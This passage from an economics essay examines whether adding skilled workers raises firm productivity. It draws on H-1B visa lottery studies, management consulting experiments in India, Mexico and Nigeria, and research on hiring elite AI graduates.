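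The people in both studies were already very good at their jobs, so these losses do not come from inexperience in the profession. These results weaken Patel's assumption of a thousand more of the *best colleague*, because that colleague is so good partly from knowing this particular firm, and a brilliant outsider would start without that knowledge.

### What it costs to hire and train someone

Some of the best figures come from *The Costs of Hiring Skilled Workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012), which analysed surveys of Swiss firms that had hired people with vocational qualifications. The average cost of a hire was between 10 and 17 weeks of the worker's wages, including advertising and interviews, training, and the output lost while the recruit was still learning.

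That is much less than in the invented example, where the firm loses 0.7 of a year's output per newcomer, because the newcomer produces half a unit less and a colleague produces a fifth of a unit less. If the Swiss costs were all lost output, and output were proportional to wages, a firm that doubled its staff would produce 10% to 16% less per head in the first year, rather than 35% less. A firm could recover from that well within two years. But the Swiss figures are for ordinary hiring, in which a few recruits join many experienced colleagues. Doubling the staff at once would probably cost more per person, and a research scientist may take longer to settle in than a technician with a standard qualification.

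### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted that this was a great oversimplification. He argued that somebody has to divide up the work again, experienced programmers have to stop work to train the new ones, and more people need more communication. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of fifteen has 105.

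Whether the law holds depends on how much work is left. A team of ten programmers might need four more months to finish a project. If their manager adds five newcomers, who produce nothing for two months and each take up 40% of a colleague's time, the team works at the rate of eight programmers for those two months and then at the rate of fifteen. It finishes after 3.6 months, about 12 days early, but the firm pays for 54 months of programmers' time instead of 40. If the original team had needed only two more months, the same recruits would have made the project about eight days late.

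Abdel-Hamid (1989) reached a similar conclusion in *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing*, using a much more detailed computer simulation of a project. In the simulation, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive, but did not always make it later. This result depends on assumptions about how long newcomers take to learn, so it tests Brooks's reasoning more than what happens in real projects. Managers tend to add people to the projects already in the worst trouble, so a direct test would need to assign extra staff at random among similar late projects.

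## Visa lotteries that gave some firms skilled workers by chance

Testing directly what extra staff do for a firm requires assigning them at random. The American immigration service has done this several times to ration H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs for three years, with the option of renewal. The employer must apply for a named person and pay fees of $2,000 to $10,000, excluding lawyers' costs. Since fiscal year 2004, private firms have been able to obtain 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from an American university.

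The service accepts applications in order of arrival. If the last day's applications outnumber the remaining visas, it chooses among that day's applications by lottery. It held four small lotteries in 2005 and 2006. In April 2007, 123,480 applications for the 65,000 ordinary visas arrived within two days, so all went into the lottery, and each had a 53% chance of success.

### Why chance matters

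*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) uses American tax and patent records to compare firms that hired at least one new H-1B worker between 2003 and 2008 with all firms. The firms that hired these workers had 423 employees on average, against 22 for all firms. They also grew faster and obtained about 2.2 patents a year, against 0.07. The visas might have caused these differences, but thriving firms also have more reason to apply for visas.

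A lottery separates the two explanations because it picks the winning applications at random. Firms with many applications still win more visas, so Doran and colleagues counted only the wins that a firm owed to luck. A firm with four applications in a lottery where 55% succeed can expect 2.2 visas. If it wins three, it has 0.8 more than expected. The economists related these surpluses to what happened at the firms afterwards.

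### The lotteries of 2005 and 2006

The four small lotteries covered 2,750 firms and 7,243 applications. At firms with ten or fewer employees, an extra visa reduced the number of *other* workers by 1.52 in the first year, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.89 to 2.15. The reduction was 1.36 at firms with up to 30 employees (0.63 to 2.09) and 2.05 at firms of all sizes (0.43 to 3.67). These are effects on the median firm. The estimate of the average effect across firms of all sizes is imprecise, ranging from 66 fewer workers to 41 more, because large employers gain and lose many people for unrelated reasons.

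This is called *crowding out*, where the new hire takes the place of someone the firm would otherwise have employed. All three intervals for the median firm include a reduction of one other employee, so the results are consistent with one-for-one replacement. Doran and colleagues suggest that if the true figure is higher, visa holders may work harder than the people they replace, perhaps because they hope for permanent residence. They also consider whether one full-time recruit replaced several part-timers, but that would have raised pay per employee, which did not rise.

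An extra visa lowered pay per employee by $4,861 a year at firms with up to ten employees (interval: a fall of $168 to $9,553). At firms with up to 30, the fall was $2,725, with an interval from a fall of $5,977 to a rise of $527. Profits rose by $11,469 a year at firms with up to 30 employees (interval: a rise of $201 to $22,736). At firms with up to ten, the estimated rise was $6,519, with an interval from a fall of $6,943 to a rise of $19,979. The three economists' other methods gave mixed results for both pay and profits.

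Doran and colleagues did not measure productivity, but these figures allow a rough estimate, since value added consists mostly of pay and profit. Among firms with up to 30 employees, the median firm had ten, so an extra $11,469 of profit is about $1,150 per employee, which is less than the estimated fall in pay per employee. Combining medians is crude and the intervals are wide, but the figures show no sign of a sharp rise in value added per employee.

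The result for innovation is less precise than it looks. Doran and colleagues report that an extra visa changed patenting over the following eight years by 0.03% at firms with up to ten employees, with an interval from −0.42% to 0.47%. These percentages come from the inverse hyperbolic sine, a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and also accepts zeros. But near zero it returns roughly the number itself, so a change of 0.0047 on this scale is not a 0.47% change in patents. These firms averaged 0.023 patents a year, or about 0.010 on the transformed scale, so the upper end of the interval is nearly half the average. For firms of all sizes, the upper end is about 13% of the average.

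A second method, designed for counts, gave an interval from −0.0108 to 0.0021, which the economists again read as percentages. An estimate based on so few patents could hardly be that precise in percentage terms. If the figures are instead changes in the number of patents per year, the upper end is about 9% of the average for the smallest firms. Doran and colleagues describe the effect on innovation as insignificant and at most modest. That seems fair for the number of patents, but a moderate percentage increase remains possible.

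Most applications were for "systems analysis and programming". Doran and colleagues compared the salaries with those of computing jobs in the same state, and the closest matches were support specialists, technicians and systems administrators, who earned less than programmers and software engineers. Few of these recruits seem to have been paid like the geniuses Patel asked Cowen about.

### The lottery of April 2007

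The 2007 lottery reached far more firms, but the immigration service returned the losing applications without keeping a record. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) used a form that employers must first file with the Department of Labor to estimate which employers had lost. The form is free, and firms often file more than they use. Even after some corrections, the forms implied 182,951 applications, about 50% more than there really were. The economists then dropped firms whose results were very unlikely to have come from the lottery, such as those with seven or more apparent applications and no wins.

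That left about 20,000 firms, which together employed 16 million people. Census Bureau records from 25 states gave the pay, education and country of birth of each worker at 13,500 of these firms. The economists compared changes at luckier and unluckier firms in the same industry. The two groups had followed similar trends before the lottery. Their staff numbers diverged in the last quarter of 2007, when the luckier firms' recruits could legally start work.

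Each win added 0.83 employees, and the difference lasted until the data end in 2011. The interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from −0.05 to 1.70. The 0.83 consists of 0.29 foreign-born graduates, 0.10 American-born graduates and 0.44 people without degrees. The interval for American-born graduates is −0.09 to 0.29, so there is no sign that the firms employed fewer of them on balance.

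The figure of 0.29 is surprisingly low, since a visa for a foreign graduate should add one foreign graduate. Some losing firms evidently found other foreigners, because losers employed more Mexicans and Canadians than winners did, and people from those two countries can use a different visa. Some winners may also have let other immigrants go, and some successful applicants may have taken jobs elsewhere. Mahajan and colleagues cannot say how much each factor contributed.

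The effect was concentrated in small firms. At firms with up to ten employees, a win added 1.01 workers (0.35 to 1.66), including 0.46 foreign-born graduates and 0.18 American-born graduates. At firms with ten to 100 employees, a win added 0.20 workers, which could be due to chance. At larger firms, it appears to have made no difference.

Firms that won all their applications were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be operating in a given later year than firms that lost all of them. Mahajan and colleagues report that the winners' revenue was also more than 20% higher, but this figure counts closed firms as having zero revenue. The transformation they used, the same one as in the patent results, treats a closure as a very large fall. For a firm with sales of $1 million, closing counts as a fall of 14.5 units if the data are in dollars and 7.6 if they are in thousands. Preventing 2.5% of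 firms from closing would then raise the average by 0.36 or 0.19, and the reported effect is 0.27. Better survival alone could account for most or all of the apparent growth in revenue. Mahajan and colleagues agree that survival helps to explain it.

Among firms that stayed open, revenue per worker is the most relevant measure for the 20% yardstick. It rose by 1.9% at firms whose lottery entries all won, relative to firms whose entries all lost, with a confidence interval of about −0.6% to 4.5%. Average pay rose by 1.2%. Either result could be due to chance. Both are averages over the years up to 2011, so the recruits had plenty of time to settle in. Revenue per worker differs slightly from labour productivity because it includes the cost of bought-in inputs. The revenue estimate may also be slightly too low, because the winners that stayed open include weak firms that would have closed if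 they had lost, but even the top of the interval is far below 20%.

Mahajan and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 2020 lotteries, for which the government did keep records of the losers. Winners again grew and were more likely to survive, by 1.6 percentage points. Their revenue per worker was 1.8% lower, a difference that chance could explain. The agreement on survival and growth makes it less likely that errors in counting applications produced the 2007 results. Economic conditions also differed, since the 2007 recruits arrived just before a deep recession and the 2020 recruits during a recovery.

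### Which firms and workers gained

In an earlier version of *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (2024), Mahajan, Morales and colleagues examined which firms grew most. At a firm paying average wages, winning the lottery for every application raised employment by 6.4%. At a firm whose wages were one standard deviation higher, the increase was 10.8 percentage points larger. Firms with higher revenue per worker before the lottery also gained more staff. Firms with a larger share of graduates added significantly more foreign-born graduates, but their extra growth in total employment was not statistically significant.

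This pattern fits Kremer's model, in which a good worker adds more when their colleagues are also good. But the lottery did not randomly assign wages or productivity to firms, so the pattern may have another explanation, such as high-wage firms having more customers waiting.

The pay of existing staff also suggests that the new recruits complemented most colleagues, making them slightly more valuable, but competed with a few. At winning firms with fewer than 100 employees, pay rose by about 3% for workers without degrees and by 4% to 5% for graduates aged 40 or under who had joined recently. Young American-born graduates who had been there longer lost 5.4% of their pay and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to stay, but they made up only about 4% of existing staff. Counting the American-born graduates at a firm would not reveal these different effects.

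### Start-ups

*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021) used the lotteries to study start-ups. Start-ups that won the lottery for a larger share of their visa applications obtained more outside funding and more patents, and they more often listed on the stock market or were sold to another company.

A single recruit might matter most at a start-up. A five-person company could fail if it lost the only engineer who understood its product. But funding and exits are imperfect measures of a start-up's productivity, because they partly reflect what investors expect. A start-up can raise money for years while producing very little per worker.

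The start-ups' measured win rates may also have been inaccurate. Mahajan and colleagues point out that Dimmock and his co-authors used simple counts of the preliminary Labor Department forms. A start-up that filed the form, ran into trouble and never applied for the visa would look like a lottery loser. If it then failed, its failure would look like an effect of losing the lottery. Mahajan and colleagues corrected their own counts partly to avoid this problem.

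### Why the results differ

The disagreement about employment is clearest at firms with up to ten employees. The table shows the change in *total* staff per visa won, including the recruit. A figure of 1 means the recruit displaced no other worker, and 0 means the recruit took the place of someone the firm would otherwise have employed.

| Analysis | Lottery | Change in total staff | 95% interval |
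|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues, main analysis | 2005 and 2006 | −0.52 | −1.15 to 0.11 |
| Doran and colleagues, additional analysis | April 2007 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | April 2007 | 1.01 | 0.35 to 1.66 |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to which firms entered each lottery. In 2005 and 2006, many firms had already obtained visas without a draw earlier in the season. By their reconstruction, 63% of the firms in the ordinary lottery of 2005 had already secured at least one H-1B worker that season, and the median firm had two. No firm in the ordinary lottery of 2007 had yet secured any. The earlier lotteries therefore mostly measure the effect of one more visa, while the 2007 lottery also captures the effect of having any. The first expert also adds far more than the second in the knowledge-hierarchy model.

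This explanation is plausible. Mahajan and colleagues document the difference between the firms but do not test whether it produced the different results. One test would be to split the earlier sample by whether a firm already had a visa.

The table also shows that the choice of lottery cannot fully explain the gap between the estimates, so differences in method must explain some of it. Doran and colleagues analysed the April 2007 lottery as a check on their main result, and for small firms their interval does not overlap with that of Mahajan and colleagues. Doran and colleagues compared winners with a constructed group of likely losers, and warned that they could not rule out bias from firms that filed the Labor Department form but never applied. Mahajan and colleagues removed applications under the separate quota for advanced degrees, dropped the improbable cases and compared each firm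 with its own past. Their results held up when they changed the control variables, and the 2020 lotteries support their finding of growth. Mahajan and colleagues do not show which of their changes to the method moves the estimate from 0.22 to 1.01.

For patents, Doran and colleagues did test whether they had picked unpromising firms. Firms that applied on the last day were larger than other applicants and had patented more, which should have made a gain easier to find. They also used several methods to repeat the analysis on firms that had already patented, and the more precise methods showed no increase. Even so, their main result may be compatible with that of Dimmock and his co-authors, because the results from the 2005 and 2006 lotteries do not rule out a modest percentage rise in patents at small firms.

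The two groups of economists disagree less about who gets displaced than their headline figures imply. Doran and colleagues could not observe nationality directly, but their estimates suggest that at least some of the displaced workers were other foreigners. Mahajan and colleagues also find signs of crowding out in that group.

### What one extra visa can measure

About half of the employers in the 2007 lottery appear to have filed a single application, but one recruit is a considerable addition to a small firm. In the earlier lotteries, the median firm among those with up to ten employees had six, so one visa hire was equivalent to a sixth of its workforce. Because of crowding out, however, a win in 2007 added only about 0.6 of a graduate, even at firms of that size.

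As the constant-elasticity formula showed, additions this small are weak evidence of what would happen if skilled staff became ten times as plentiful. Cases where many experts arrived at once are better evidence.

Many firms that lost the lottery hired somebody else, sometimes at greater cost, and large firms seem to have filled almost all of the positions this way. Comparing winners with losers therefore measures only how much a firm gains from hiring the person it asked for instead of its next-best option. If the next-best option is nearly as good, the measured gain will be close to zero even when the work is very valuable.

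## Field experiments that gave firms outside experts

Firms that lost the visa lottery could often hire someone else, but in these experiments most firms that were not offered help went without it. In the Mexican experiment, for example, only about 10% of those firms used management consultants. The experiments therefore come closer to measuring what an expert adds. However, the experts knew about management, marketing and accounting rather than engineering, and most stayed for less than a year.

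### Diagnosis and hands-on help in India

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 17 large, family-owned Indian textile firms, which were about 20 years old on average and had around 270 employees each. Consultants from an international firm spent a month at each of 20 plants, compared its methods with a list of 38 practices in areas such as quality control, inventory and sales, and recommended changes. They then stayed four more months at 14 of the plants, which belonged to 11 randomly chosen firms, to help managers introduce the practices and adjust them until employees could carry them out easily. The other six plants received only the first month of consulting and some later visits to collect data.

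Every plant received the diagnosis and recommendations, so the difference between the groups measures the value of help with implementation. Plants that had this help increased their use of the 38 practices by about 38 percentage points, or roughly 14 practices. Plants with only a diagnosis increased theirs by 12 points, or four to five practices. Some of those 12 points might have come without any consultants, but the experiment had no plants without a diagnosis to compare them with.

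The extra help raised productivity by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, it also led firms to open more plants. The first-year gain is just short of the 20% yardstick, with a second year left. It also excludes any gain from the diagnosis itself. But the comparison group had only six plants, so the true gain could be noticeably higher or lower than 17%.

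The consultants added too little labour to explain the gain. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of trials of business support, reports that they spent 273 hours per plant on those that received only a diagnosis and 781 hours per plant on the others. The difference of about 500 hours is a quarter of one employee's working year. Even in a plant with only ten skilled staff, this would have increased skilled work by 2.5%, and output by less than that under the constant-elasticity formula. The consultants must therefore have changed how the plants used their existing workers and machines. In the formula of Chatterji and colleagues, they raised A, the firm's total factor productivity.

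Bloom and colleagues conclude that a lack of information was the main reason the firms had not already adopted practices that seemed so profitable. In the 2011 version of the paper, they add that many Indian firms did not at first know that modern management practices existed or what difference they made. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, partly because better-run rivals had too little managerial time to expand, an explanation close to Penrose's argument.

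For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The plants in the experiment had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, because managers had left and directors had too little time. But the treated plants still used many more of the practices than the control plants and, according to the working paper, still performed better.

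Innovation Growth Lab reports a long-run rise of 26.7% in looms per employee, after a cut of about a quarter in the number of employees. This measures equipment per worker rather than value added per worker, so it can't be compared directly with the yardstick. As with the bakery that replaced its bookkeeper, some of the gain came from needing fewer people.

Many of the practices had spread to the same firms' other plants, but few had spread to other firms. This matters for step 4 of the sceptical argument, because it shows that a firm could gain 17% in a year while its competitors, with the same practices available to them, learned almost nothing from it over nine years.

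### A year of consulting in Mexico

Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, tested a more varied kind of help on 432 firms in the state of Puebla. The firms were in manufacturing, services and commerce, and averaged 14 full-time employees. The state government offered 150 of them, chosen at random, a local consultant for four hours a week for a year from March 2008. Four hours a week is a tenth of a full-time job, or less than 1% of the average firm's labour. The smallest firms had to pay only 10% of the market price, yet 80 of the 150 firms accepted. Most of those that declined said they no longer had the money.

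The 80 participants had been much more productive than the other 70 firms before the programme began, so comparing only the participants with the 282 firms that received no offer would exaggerate the effect of consulting. Bruhn and colleagues therefore compared all 150 firms offered consulting with the 282. One to four months after the consulting ended, TFP was 0.21 standard deviations higher among the 150 (standard error 0.11). Their return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the firm owns, was 0.22 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.13).

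Because the firms varied so widely, a small effect in standard deviations can be a large percentage change. Converted from the published estimates, 0.21 standard deviations is a 31% rise in TFP, with a 95% confidence interval from −1% to 73%. When Bruhn and colleagues drop the top and bottom 1% of values, the estimate falls to 23%. The result for return on assets is less reliable and weakens under some of their other methods.

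The estimated gain in TFP would therefore count as a sharp improvement, but the data are also compatible with no gain. Two facts suggest that the true figure is lower than the estimate. First, the calculation uses sales from a single month, February 2009, but average sales over the three months to February were almost identical in the two groups. Second, only 53% of the firms accepted the offer. If the others gained nothing, the participants' TFP must have risen by about 66% for the estimate to be right, although the consultant came for only half a day a week. It is hard to believe that the average participant gained that much, though a few firms in deep trouble might. For example, Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year (with a Consultant) Makes* (2018) describes a pet shop that could not pay its eight employees and later increased its profits by 50%.

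The experiment's best-known result is a later 57% rise in employment, which Bruhn and colleagues round to about 50% in their summary. Kellogg Insight attributes the rise to the firms that received consulting, but the figure applies to all firms that were offered it. The figure comes from social security records, which covered 253 of the 432 firms. To protect confidentiality, officials released only averages and standard deviations for each group.

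| Year | Average employees, offered consulting | Average employees, not offered | Standard deviation, offered | Standard deviation, not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 13 | 16 |
| 2006 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 12 | 19 |
| 2010 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 36 | 21 |
| 2011 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 67 | 20 |
| 2012 | 14.6 | 10.1 | 68 | 21 |
| 2013 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 90 | 20 |
| 2014 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 79 | 22 |

Bruhn and colleagues treat the 14 averages as 14 observations and estimate a gain of 5.8 employees, with a standard error of 1.3. The estimate is less precise than it looks because the same firms appear in every year, so the 14 averages contain much less information than 14 independent measurements would. No single year's gap is statistically significant. Even in 2013, when the gap was widest, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large more than a third of the time.

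The standard deviations also suggest that a few firms may account for the result. Among the 89 firms with an offer, the standard deviation of employment rose from 12 in 2006 to 90 in 2013, while the other group's barely changed. One firm that had grown to about 850 employees would be enough to explain the increase, and it would add more than nine employees to the group's average, which is more than the whole estimated effect. Checking this would require records for individual firms, but Bruhn and colleagues acknowledge that outliers may have influenced their estimate for wages. Some firms may also have started registering existing workers instead of hiring new ones, although Bruhn and colleagues argue that this would have shown up sooner.

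The firms made fairly ordinary changes. Firms offered consulting were 13 percentage points more likely to have started a new marketing effort and 8 points more likely to keep formal accounts. A broader index of business processes showed no clear improvement, perhaps because each consultant worked on different problems.

Bruhn and colleagues mention two earlier studies with different results. When Karlan and other co-authors gave very small firms one-to-one consulting, the firms' performance fell at first and showed no long-run gain. Giorcelli studied Italian companies whose managers visited American firms in the 1950s and found little immediate benefit but growing returns after five, ten and fifteen years.

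### Hiring a specialist in Nigeria

*Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared giving firms a consultant, who mostly advises, with giving them an employee, who does the work. Of the randomised trials, it probably comes closest to testing the effect of hiring skilled staff. It randomly assigned 753 firms in Lagos and Abuja, with equal odds, to five groups of about 150. The firms had 2 to 15 workers and average profits of about $1,000 a month.

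- One group received business training for the owner, with 25 hours online and 12 days in person, at about $2,000 per firm.
- A second received 88 hours of consulting over six to nine months, at about $4,000 per firm.
- A third could use a recruitment agency to hire a full-time marketing or accounting specialist, with a wage subsidy that shrank over eight months. This cost about $2,000 per firm.
- A fourth could use a similar subsidy to pay an outside marketing or accounting firm, whose specialist typically came one day a week.
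- The fifth received nothing.

About 80% of the firms in the two specialist groups chose marketing or sales, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit* (2022).

Training the owner had no clear effect on how the firms worked. Anderson and McKenzie report in VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) that the share of marketing practices in use rose by 8 to 10 percentage points in the two groups with specialists. The gains were about the same after one year and after two. The economists checked 21 of the 41 practices through photographs, visits and online records instead of relying on the owners' word. Independent scorers rated websites and social media pages without knowing which group a firm belonged to.

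Over two years, both consulting and outsourcing significantly increased sales, profits and employment. In the World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something*, McKenzie estimates that outsourcing raised monthly profit by $98 in the second year, or about 10% of the original average. At that rate, the extra profit covers the $1,315 subsidy in 13 or 14 months. The specialists helped firms find out what customers wanted, introduce new products and attract buyers through social media.

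Of the groups in the experiment, the firms that hired a specialist in-house come closest to testing Patel's question, but their result is the least informative. Anderson and McKenzie cannot rule out that hiring had as large an effect as consulting or outsourcing, or that it had no effect. They had planned to recruit 2,000 firms, but delays in the programme left them with fewer.

The recruits were not much like Patel's best colleague either. Innovation Growth Lab describes them as about 29 years old on average, with three and a half years' experience. The outside specialists were more experienced, and 59% of them had a postgraduate degree, compared with 32% of the recruits. A small firm might reasonably prefer one day a week from an experienced person to five from a junior one. But the experiment can't separate the effect of seniority from that of the type of contract, because the two groups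 differed in both.

A full-time recruit also adds between 7% and 50% to the staff of firms this size. If a firm with five workers hires a sixth, its value added must rise by 44% to meet the 20% yardstick for labour productivity. An outside specialist is not on the payroll, so a rise of 20% would be enough if the firm hired nobody else. But firms that outsourced did take on more staff, and their profits rose by only about 10%. The programme was meant to help firms grow, and they did, but these figures give little reason to think that value added per worker rose by 20%.

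About a third of the firms in the two specialist groups were still paying for the same service more than a year after the subsidies ended. The help seems to have been worth its full price to those firms. The others may have found it too expensive or learned enough to continue alone.

### Why the gains were large, and where they might be smaller

The Indian plants lacked many of the 38 practices that, according to Innovation Growth Lab, almost all American, European and Japanese firms already followed. In Mexico, most of the owners had no formal management training. Of the eight firms that Bruhn and colleagues examined closely, five worked with their consultants on accounting and record keeping, and five on clarifying who was responsible for what. The Nigerian owners were highly educated, but none already had someone else handling both their accounts and their marketing.

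The experts also knew the solutions in advance. They only had to recognise which standard practices a firm lacked, such as inventory tracking or Facebook advertising, and adapt them to the firm.

Owners were willing to let them do this. Senior managers at the Indian firms spent at least one day a week on the project, and the Mexican and Nigerian firms had all applied for help. These samples would not include owners who see no problem or who fear what an outsider may find. A later section covers why organisations so often ignore good advice.

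A well-run firm in a rich country differs from the firms in these experiments mainly in having fewer practices left to adopt. In India, hands-on help led firms to adopt 26 percentage points more of the practices and raised their productivity by 17%. If every practice raised productivity equally, a firm that already used 90% of them could gain only about 6.5% by adopting the rest. The real gain might well be smaller, because a firm that chooses sensibly will have adopted the most useful practices first. The knowledge-hierarchy model also implies a small gain, because an expert adds little where the staff can already solve nearly every problem she can.

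Rich countries have badly run firms too. Bruhn and colleagues cite evidence of enormous differences in management and productivity between firms, though Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* notes that the productivity gaps are especially large in developing countries. A poorly managed factory in Ohio might gain as much from consultants as one near Mumbai. The experiments don't include such a factory, but company records from Belgium, covered in the next section, offer some evidence on consulting in a rich country.

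Once a firm has caught up, an expert can help it only by finding something that other firms don't yet do. The expert has no list of 38 items to work from, and neither the expert nor the owner can know beforehand whether an idea will work. Finding out may require trials, which take up machines and managers' time, and some will fail. The result could be worth far more than 17%, or nothing. Patel's thousand brilliant colleagues would presumably spend much of their time on this kind of work, at least in firms that are already well run, but none of the three experiments tested it.

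## Company records of elite hires, consultants and staff quality

The experts in the three experiments brought known solutions to firms that lacked them. Company records provide evidence on recruits who work at the frontier of their field, often in firms that are already successful. These records can cover far more firms than an experiment, but the firms chose whom to hire and when, so good hires may be a result of success rather than its cause.

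### Students of leading AI scientists

In a preliminary paper, *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers of about 2,000 leading AI scientists. The scientists were the top 0.2% of authors by h-index in each of ten AI subfields, such as robotics and computer vision. An h-index is a score that is high for people who have written many highly cited papers. The team used dissertation records, CVs and laboratory websites to identify more than 30,000 students and postdocs, about 22,000 of them in the United States. They then used LinkedIn and similar data to find which had worked for companies listed on the American stock market. These recruits probably resemble Patel's best colleague more than most of the visa holders did.

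The listed firms that hired at least one such graduate were on average larger, older, more profitable and more productive than those that hired none, so a direct comparison would say little. Baviskar and colleagues instead estimated this equation:

log(value added) = α log(capital) + γ log(employees) + δ log(elite graduates) + other terms

The other terms include research spending, a constant for each firm and a constant for each year. The firm's constant absorbs anything about the firm that never changes, such as a famous name. δ therefore shows whether a firm produces more than usual when it has hired more elite graduates than usual. Because the equation also accounts for capital and staff numbers, δ measures the link between elite graduates and TFP.

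The estimates of δ range from 0.062 to 0.13. Baviskar and colleagues take this to mean that doubling the number of elite graduates raises value added by 6.2% to 13%, and their abstract gives 8% to 13% for firms that hire them. Both ranges are slightly too high. With a δ of 0.13, doubling the graduates multiplies value added by 2^0.13, a rise of 9.4%. The corrected range is 4.4% to 9.4% for value added and 3.7% to 9.0% for labour productivity. At the main estimate for labour productivity, a firm would need about 7.5 times as many elite graduates to meet the 20% yardstick.

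That might still be only a few people, which makes the result hard to take at face value. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees and a value added of $150 million goes from one elite graduate to two. The main TFP estimate implies a gain of 7.3%, or about $11 million a year, from a recruit who increases the staff by 0.1%. A few inventors are worth that much, but it seems implausible that the average one is. More likely, a firm that hires a second elite graduate is also hiring other engineers, collecting data and changing its products, and part of the gain attributed to the graduate comes from those changes.

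The timing also raises doubts. The abstract describes effects that strengthen over time, but the estimates shrink when Baviskar and colleagues relate value added to the number of graduates in earlier years. Across all firms, δ is 0.102 for the current year's number and 0.087 for the previous year's. In the information industry, it falls from 0.086 to 0.072 with a one-year lag and 0.062 with a two-year lag. If recruits took months to become useful, one would expect the estimates to rise with the lag.

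Baviskar and colleagues report that a firm's *future* hiring of elite graduates does not predict its current value added. This makes it less likely that firms hire such graduates after an unusually good year. A common cause, such as a new chief executive with plans for AI, could still affect both hiring and value added. Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully account for changes in management, strategy or other digital investment.

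More than half of the association between elite graduates and value added also comes from firms that had become bigger, since δ falls from 0.279 to 0.108 when the equation includes capital and employees. Baviskar and colleagues measure value added as sales minus the cost of goods sold, and in their appendix they also subtract overheads. In company accounts, these costs usually include some of the firm's own wages, which are part of true value added. This usually makes their measure too low, so a 7% rise in it may be a smaller percentage rise in true value added.

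The paper's event study has a larger headline result, but it compares firms in the years before and after their first AI patent, not their first elite hire. Baviskar and colleagues matched each patenting firm with a similar firm that had no AI patents. The two groups followed similar paths for the five years before the patent. Five years after it, the patenting firms had 25% to 30% more value added than their matches, after allowing for capital, staff and research spending. Firms with more elite graduates also obtain more AI patents, so Baviskar and colleagues infer that these graduates help firms obtain patents, which in turn raise productivity.

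The first step in this argument is weak because the event study does not test whether hiring caused the patents. The 25% to 30% also overstates what a firm could expect when it makes the hire, because the figure excludes firms that hired elite graduates and got nothing patentable from them.

### Growth without higher productivity

An earlier study of AI recruits, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), found that firms grew without becoming more productive. The researchers used the job histories of 535 million people and 180 million job advertisements to estimate the share of each American firm's staff with AI skills. They identified the skills most closely related to machine learning, computer vision and language processing by checking which skills appeared together in the advertisements, then looked for those skills in people's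 CVs.

They compared the change in this share between 2010 and 2018 with the change in the firm's results. A rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms differ, was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. Growth began two to three years after the investment. Sales and staff rose almost equally, and neither sales per worker nor TFP changed significantly. The firms obtained more trademarks and product patents, but not more patents on production processes.

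Babina and colleagues went further than Baviskar and colleagues in separating cause from effect. Some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research before there was much commercial interest in it. When those universities began to produce more AI graduates, these firms could hire them more easily than other firms. The extra AI hiring that came from these connections also predicted growth. This makes it less likely that success alone explains the hiring, although the connections might have helped the firms in other ways.

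This is encouraging for Patel's question about growth, but against the 20% yardstick it is a null result, like that of the 2007 visa lottery. A firm that uses its recruits to launch products may need more salespeople, machines and support staff for each product, and so grow with about the same output per head.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, used a new measure of AI-skilled employment and found that it was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, gives the size of the link for 2018 to 2024. Where the share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation, sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points and TFP by an extra 7.5. That is a little over one point a year, so the gain over two years would be about a tenth of the yardstick.

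Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to *organisation capital*, meaning lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm efficiently, which its staff acquire by doing the work. By their classification, 58% of AI jobs help to build it, against 31% of other jobs. Babina reports in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains are especially strong at firms that began with little of it. If this explanation is right, the earlier recruits may have been building organisation capital that had not yet produced gains by 2018. But AI itself also improved greatly between the two periods, so the later recruits may have had better tools, and we can't tell from the association which explanation is correct.

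Initial losses could also have hidden later gains. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that American manufacturers became less productive when they first used AI and gained in the medium term. The researchers saw signs of a costly adjustment: more half-finished goods, purchases of robots and job cuts. A study that averages firms in the early years with firms in the later ones may find no effect. This would explain the 2024 result better than it explains Baviskar and colleagues' estimates, which are highest in that year.

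The difference in time periods cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Baviskar and colleagues' records run from 1990 to 2024, which includes the years in which the 2024 study found no gain. One could check by splitting their sample at 2018. If the link with productivity appeared only after that year, the two studies would agree.

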